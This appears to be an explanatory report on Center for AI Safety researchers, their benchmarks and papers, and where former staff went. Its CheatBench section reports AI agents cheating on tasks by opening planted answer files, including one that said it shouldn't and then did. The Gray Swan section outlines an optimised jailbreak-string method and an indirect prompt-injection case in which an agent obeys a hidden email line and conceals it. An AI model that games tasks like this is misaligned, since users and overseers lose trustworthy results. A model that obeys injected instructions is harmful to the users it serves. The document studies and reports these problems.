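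If a model's choices are consistent, one can give every event a score, or utility, so that the model tends to choose the event with the higher one. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for some randomness by treating each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the same function as in the GELU. If x has a mean one point higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Events with equal means should split the choices evenly.

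This only works if preferences aren't circular. A model that prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot has no consistent ranking. Choosing at random would make a quarter of all sets of three options circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

That is good evidence of consistency, at least on questions of this form, but weaker evidence that the preferences guide what a model does. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models gave their own highest-utility answer a little over 60% of the time.

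In the most striking result, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this ratio indirectly, by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, fitting a curve for each country and comparing the curves. The ratio is very sensitive to the gap between the curves. If two curves have the same slope, doubling the gap turns 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. The bias may well be real, but the exact ratio deserves little weight, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

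Mazeika also sits on a scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including how to assess the risks of the most powerful ones. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms on June 1, 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Mazeika appears under Lithuania in the Commission's list of members. He does not work for an AI developer, though Hendrycks was still advising some when the Commission appointed Mazeika.

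### Richard Ren, Steven Basart and "AI Wellbeing"

Basart has a doctorate from the University of Chicago and was CAIS's research manager at the time of the Manifund request. He is an author on a large share of its papers, usually in the middle of the list, which fits someone who helped on many projects. In July 2024 he and Ren were joint first authors of *Safetywashing*, which examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure how capable a model is.

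Ren's affiliation is less clear. Zou's 2023 paper listed him at the University of Pennsylvania. In early 2025, one paper listed him at CAIS and another, three weeks later, at Pennsylvania, perhaps because he was moving between them or because someone updated one of the lists. By September 2026 he listed only CAIS. He was one of four joint first authors of MASK, the honesty test that xAI adopted. MASK distinguishes a model's beliefs from its statements under pressure, and Ren and his co-authors found that larger models had more knowledge but were no more honest.

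In April 2026, Ren, Kunyang Li (not Nathaniel Li) and Mazeika extended the work on preferences to pleasure and pain in *AI Wellbeing*. Language models sound happy when they succeed and sad when users insult them, and the paper examines whether this is only imitation. Its 21 authors study "functional wellbeing", meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad. They do not claim that models are conscious.

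They measured this in several ways and found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models. They also found a zero point separating good experiences from bad ones, which models tried to end when they could. Creative work and kindness raised wellbeing, while insults and attempts to break a model's safeguards lowered it, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary. The team then produced "euphorics", inputs designed to raise wellbeing without making the model less capable. To test their measures, they also made some images that lower wellbeing, and they warned against doing this on a larger scale.

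The growing agreement between measures suggests that they are tracking something real, but it need not be anything like feeling. A larger model also has a more accurate representation of how people react to insults and praise. If it uses that representation to answer every test, the tests will agree even if nothing is good or bad for the model itself. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence from October, points out that Ren and colleagues define one of their main quantities as the quality of an experience "as it is lived", yet take no position on whether models have conscious experiences.

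The findings could matter even if models feel nothing. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that these states affect safety, because a model whose work has been repeatedly rejected may later act differently. If so, developers would have a practical reason to monitor these states.

### Long Phan: Humanity's Last Exam and CheatBench

Phan was a research engineer at CAIS by the time of the Manifund request, and has since led two of its most prominent benchmarks. The first, Humanity's Last Exam, was a response to models' success on MMLU. Phan, Alice Gatti and Nathaniel Li of CAIS and Ziwen Han of Scale AI were joint first authors. They released it in January 2025, and *Nature* published it a year later. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover subjects as narrow as hummingbird tendons and the translation of ancient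 Palmyrene script.

OpenAI's o1, one of the best models available at the launch, scored 8.0%. Later models have scored much higher, so the number of wrong answers in the exam's answer key now matters more.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted with published research, and it released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

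The way the organizers chose questions probably made this worse. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a model will almost always be marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of submissions have a wrong official answer and that models can solve 80% of the rest. The filter would keep nearly all the faulty questions but only a fifth of the others, so about 13% of the accepted questions would be faulty.

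Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of the paper. In their own review, experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They said such rates are normal for very difficult tests. They also argued that much of the gap with FutureHouse comes from how disagreements are counted, since their 18% becomes 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. They have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

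The reply is persuasive about the gap, since 25% is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, but it doesn't remove the problem. If even 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 85%, and small differences between models near that level would mean little.

Phan's second benchmark measures behavior instead of knowledge. Companies train AI agents by rewarding them for good results, but an agent can sometimes earn the reward without doing the work. Researchers call this reward gaming. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains tests in ten categories, each with a task, a clear expectation of honest work and a planted chance to cheat. In one, an agent in a geography contest has to use what it can see in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's hidden data point to a file with the coordinates. The agent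 is allowed to notice this clue, but trying to open the file counts as cheating.

Phan, Stephen Yang and Jason Lim share first authorship. Eight of the thirteen authors list CAIS as their affiliation. According to a footnote, others did the work while at CAIS, so they may be interns or people who have since left.

They tested nine agents and averaged each one's rates across the ten categories. The results ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. xAI's agent came last, so there is no sign that Hendrycks's advisory post at the company led to favorable treatment.

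Cheating rates varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of them but did so 62% of the time in mathematical research, which raises doubt about whether it had learned a general rule against cheating. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, wrote during a protein-design task that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step. Telling agents not to cheat often helped, but not reliably.

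The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. A company that uses the model in its own software could therefore see it behave very differently from what the ranking suggests.

It is less clear whether cheating grows with ability. On four matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. But Claude Opus 5 cheated on every creative-writing task and 95% of the knowledge-work tasks, while the newer Opus 5.5 cheated on none of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also calls the evidence mixed. Developers can evidently reduce the kinds of cheating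 that CheatBench tests, but Phan and colleagues warn that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

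## Where departing staff went

Three of CAIS's early researchers have since had especially visible careers. Nathaniel Li went to Scale AI, which was already CAIS's research partner. Thomas Woodside went into policy and co-founded a group that has campaigned for state AI laws. Andy Zou helped found Gray Swan AI, a security company. However, he was probably never on CAIS's staff, and he still listed CAIS as an affiliation in March 2026.

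### Thomas Woodside and the Secure AI Project

Woodside had most likely left CAIS by February 2024, when he was a junior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, he had earlier done research at Berkeley and CAIS. It doesn't give his job title at CAIS, so he may have been an employee or a fellow.

At CSET he wrote guides to language models for policymakers. He also urged Congress to put into law an October 2023 White House order that required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress did not do so, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

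Woodside then moved to state policy. He is co-founder and senior policy adviser of the Secure AI Project, according to The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project)*, a podcast interview probably from late 2025 or later. Nick Beckstead, his co-founder and the group's chief executive, was policy lead at CAIS and had left by February 2025. Earlier in his career, Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two large funders of AI safety.

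Woodside was a lead advocate for SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers developers who train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Those with revenue above $500 million must write a detailed safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. The framework deals with "catastrophic" risks, meaning incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Senator Scott Wiener's office says the law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers.

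SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Each company writes its own safety plan, and no outsider has to check that the company follows it. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. While the bill was before the legislature, Jeremy Kudon, an industry lobbyist, objected that no company in the United States was "accredited or credentialed" to do such audits. A representative of the Secure AI Project replied that there were ways to do them, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite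 industry concern* (2026). Both may be right, because several organizations can test a model, but it is harder to say who is qualified to certify that a company has kept its promises.

New York passed a similar law in December 2025, but without audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

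These laws complicate Hendrycks's case for a pause, which rests partly on the companies' success in blocking narrower rules. Less than two years after the veto of SB 1047, three states had passed milder laws, one of which required audits and had a leading developer's support. Hendrycks could answer that rules this mild won't prevent a catastrophe, but that is a different objection from saying that rules can't pass.

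### Nathaniel Li and Scale AI

On his website, Li describes himself as an early researcher and technical writer at CAIS who now works on "frontier risk evaluations" at Scale AI. The site is undated, but it includes a paper from April 2025, so he was at Scale then or later. He may have moved gradually, since he led a paper with several people from Scale in 2024 but still gave CAIS as his affiliation on Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025.

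Li's work hardly changed. At CAIS he had measured whether models have dangerous knowledge, and at Scale he develops benchmarks for abilities that can be used for good or harm. Developers often test their safeguards with software that sends a model one hostile message at a time. For the 2024 paper, Li and his co-authors had people attack over several turns of conversation instead, and defenses that had resisted the automated attacks failed. He also helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, on which leading models outperformed expert virologists even in the experts' own specialties.

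The main difference is that Scale now pays him. Scale sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies whose models it tests.

Li may have moved again since then. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in June 2025, and Zifan Wang, a Scale research scientist who worked with Li, was at Meta by March 2026. There is no record of Li moving to Meta.

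### Was Andy Zou ever on the staff?

Zou listed CAIS as an affiliation on his 2023 paper on representation engineering, but he appears never to have had a full-time job there. On his website, he describes himself as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, supervised by Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, and mentions no position at CAIS. In its Manifund request, CAIS included papers he had led among its achievements but did not list him as a team member.

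It is also unclear whether he has left CAIS. He co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, a paper that CAIS published in October 2025. Five months later, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) listed him at Gray Swan and as "co-affiliated" with Carnegie Mellon and CAIS. He is therefore better described as a long-standing affiliate than as a former employee.

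One document suggests otherwise. When Gray Swan launched in July 2024, it announced that its leadership team included two Carnegie Mellon professors and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety" (Gray Swan, 2024). The professors were Kolter and Fredrikson. One of the CAIS founders was presumably Hendrycks, and the other was probably Zou, since nothing else connects Oliver Zhang with the company. But CAIS credits only Hendrycks and Zhang with founding it, so Gray Swan may have been using "founders" loosely for people involved early on.

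Zou's current role at Gray Swan is unclear too. AI Frontiers described him as co-founder and chief technology officer in April 2025. By November 2026, Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* listed a leadership team of Fredrikson as chief executive, Kolter as chief scientist and two other executives. Zou may have given up the technology post and stayed on as a researcher, or left after March.

### What Gray Swan does

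Gray Swan grew out of research from July 2023, in which Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and three others showed how to find a string of characters that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. They started with a model whose internals they could see, calculated which changes to the string would make the model more likely to comply, and repeated this until it did. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, whose internals they could not see.

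A year later, Zou, Hendrycks and others proposed a defense called circuit breakers. Their training method disrupts the internal activity behind a model's harmful answers, making it hard for the model to finish such an answer even after an attacker gets it to start. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* presents this as a response to the 2023 attack.

Gray Swan launched a month after the circuit breakers paper with two products: Cygnet, a version of Meta's Llama 3 hardened against attacks, and Shade, which tests customers' AI systems automatically. It has since added Cygnal, which monitors running AI systems and blocks dangerous behavior, and Arena, a standing public competition to break AI models. In May 2026 it raised $40 million. According to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), it had more than 20 customers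 by then, and AI developers had cited it in 11 recent system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested a model.

Arena's 2025–26 work on indirect prompt injection is a good example of what the company does. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. An agent checking a user's inbox might obey a line in a marketing email and mark an urgent contract deadline as read. To succeed, attackers also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing that anything had gone wrong.

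The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. But an attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost, so even a 0.5% success rate could be useful.

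This is close to what Zou and his colleagues did with CAIS, but Gray Swan shares less. CAIS put its WMDP questions online for anyone to use. Gray Swan released its testing software and 95 attacks on one openly available model, then gave the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. Each AI developer received the attacks on its own models. Criminals could use the attacks, which is a good reason to withhold them. Withholding them also protects Gray Swan's business, because the company trains its products on Arena data.

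SB 1047 had already led to questions about whether Gray Swan would profit from regulation. Nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) said that it had no position on the bill and would never be "an AI compliance auditing company".

Kolter also has a conflict of interest. He sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to his website. OpenAI is also a customer of his company, Gray Swan, and uses its platform.

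### The dagger in "AI Wellbeing"

*AI Wellbeing* (April 2026) marks four of its authors with a dagger: Yury Orlovskiy, Rishub Tamirisa, Steven Basart and Alice Gatti. The version in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* does not explain the dagger.

Daggers sometimes mark a second tier of contributors, but people in one tier usually stand next to each other in the list, and these four are fifth, sixth, tenth and seventeenth. The dagger more likely marks people who worked on the paper at CAIS and then left, like the footnote about former contributors in *CheatBench*. Tamirisa fits that reading. On his website, Tamirisa announced a research engineering internship at CAIS in May 2024 and a move to Intology, a start-up that automates AI research, in September 2025.

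Basart was a research manager and Gatti a research engineer. Neither is named on any of the three multi-author papers CAIS has listed since April 2026. Xuwang Yin, another research engineer at the time of the Manifund request, last appears in March 2025. That request named four researchers besides Hendrycks, and only Long Phan is still on recent papers. Most of that small team has probably left, but there is no dated record of where Basart, Gatti or Yin went.

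The Remote Labor Index, an October 2025 benchmark of how much freelance work AI can do, lists Orlovskiy as one of six joint first authors, but no record confirms that he had a job at CAIS. No record confirms one for Zifan Wang either, who co-wrote the 2023 attack paper. His own site lists a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a job at Scale AI, but nothing at CAIS. The table below leaves both men out.

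### How many went where

| Destination | Number | People and latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Policy groups | 2 | Beckstead (February 2025 or later) and Woodside (probably late 2025 or later), Secure AI Project |
| AI companies | 2 | Li, Scale AI (April 2025 or later); Tamirisa, a former intern, Intology (November 2025) |
| Security start-ups | 1 | Zou, an affiliate, Gray Swan AI (March 2026) |
| Universities | 0 | Woodside was at Georgetown in 2024 |
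| Funders | 0 | None found |
| Unknown | 4 | Basart, Gatti and Yin, who have probably left; Aidan O'Gara, a former intern who helped write the newsletter |

Only Beckstead and Li are confirmed both as former staff and as holding a later job. There is no public list of everyone who has worked at CAIS, and researchers are much easier to trace than other staff because they publish papers and keep websites. The table also omits executives such as Bri Treece, whose next jobs are not on record.

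CAIS has also hired people from companies, but mostly as managers. Devin Kim, formerly of xAI, is the only recent senior hire who had done technical work at a company building leading models.

### Do moves into AI companies help safety?

Kolter thinks research does more good once companies use it. When Gray Swan raised its $40 million, he said its founders had spent their careers studying AI safety and were "putting this into practice". Hendrycks acted on a similar view in 2023. The CAIS newsletter, which he edited, had warned that a new AI company under Elon Musk would intensify competition and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, he then emailed a senior xAI employee to ask how the company planned to handle safety, which led to his being recruited as an adviser.

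There is some evidence for this view. Developers would not cite Gray Swan in their system cards if they made no use of its tests, and a company that knows about a weakness can fix it before release. But a citation doesn't show that the developer changed or delayed anything because of the results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has given a much bleaker account of work inside a company. He told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of OpenAI's AI governance staff had left. He said there was no organized walkout: "It's just people sort of individually giving up." If safety staff can't change a company's decisions, their presence may mainly make it look more careful than it is. Kokotajlo gave up his equity to speak freely, which makes his account more credible, though he was describing one company at a bad moment.

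His warning applies less directly to the people who left CAIS. None of those in the table is known to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Li and Zou went to firms that test other companies' models. They can't stop a release there, but their jobs don't depend on a single developer.

When CAIS had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time researchers, losing one would have removed more than a quarter of its research capacity, and it was already describing several projects as "significantly understaffed". The loss was smaller in practice because Li and Zou kept writing papers with their CAIS colleagues.

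The prompt-injection paper ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and employees of all three companies are among its co-authors, which makes independence harder to keep. The organizers hid the models' names from participants, so the attackers could not favor one company. But developers who help design and write up tests of their own models may also influence which weaknesses get tested.

Tamirisa's move is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. With CAIS, he led work on safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains an openly available model to remove them. In November 2025, he and his colleagues at Intology announced Locus, an AI system that outperformed human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Automating AI research is a large step toward the recursive self-improvement that CAIS now accuses Anthropic of racing to build. He may think such systems will also speed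 up safety research, but neither he nor Li explains his move on his website.
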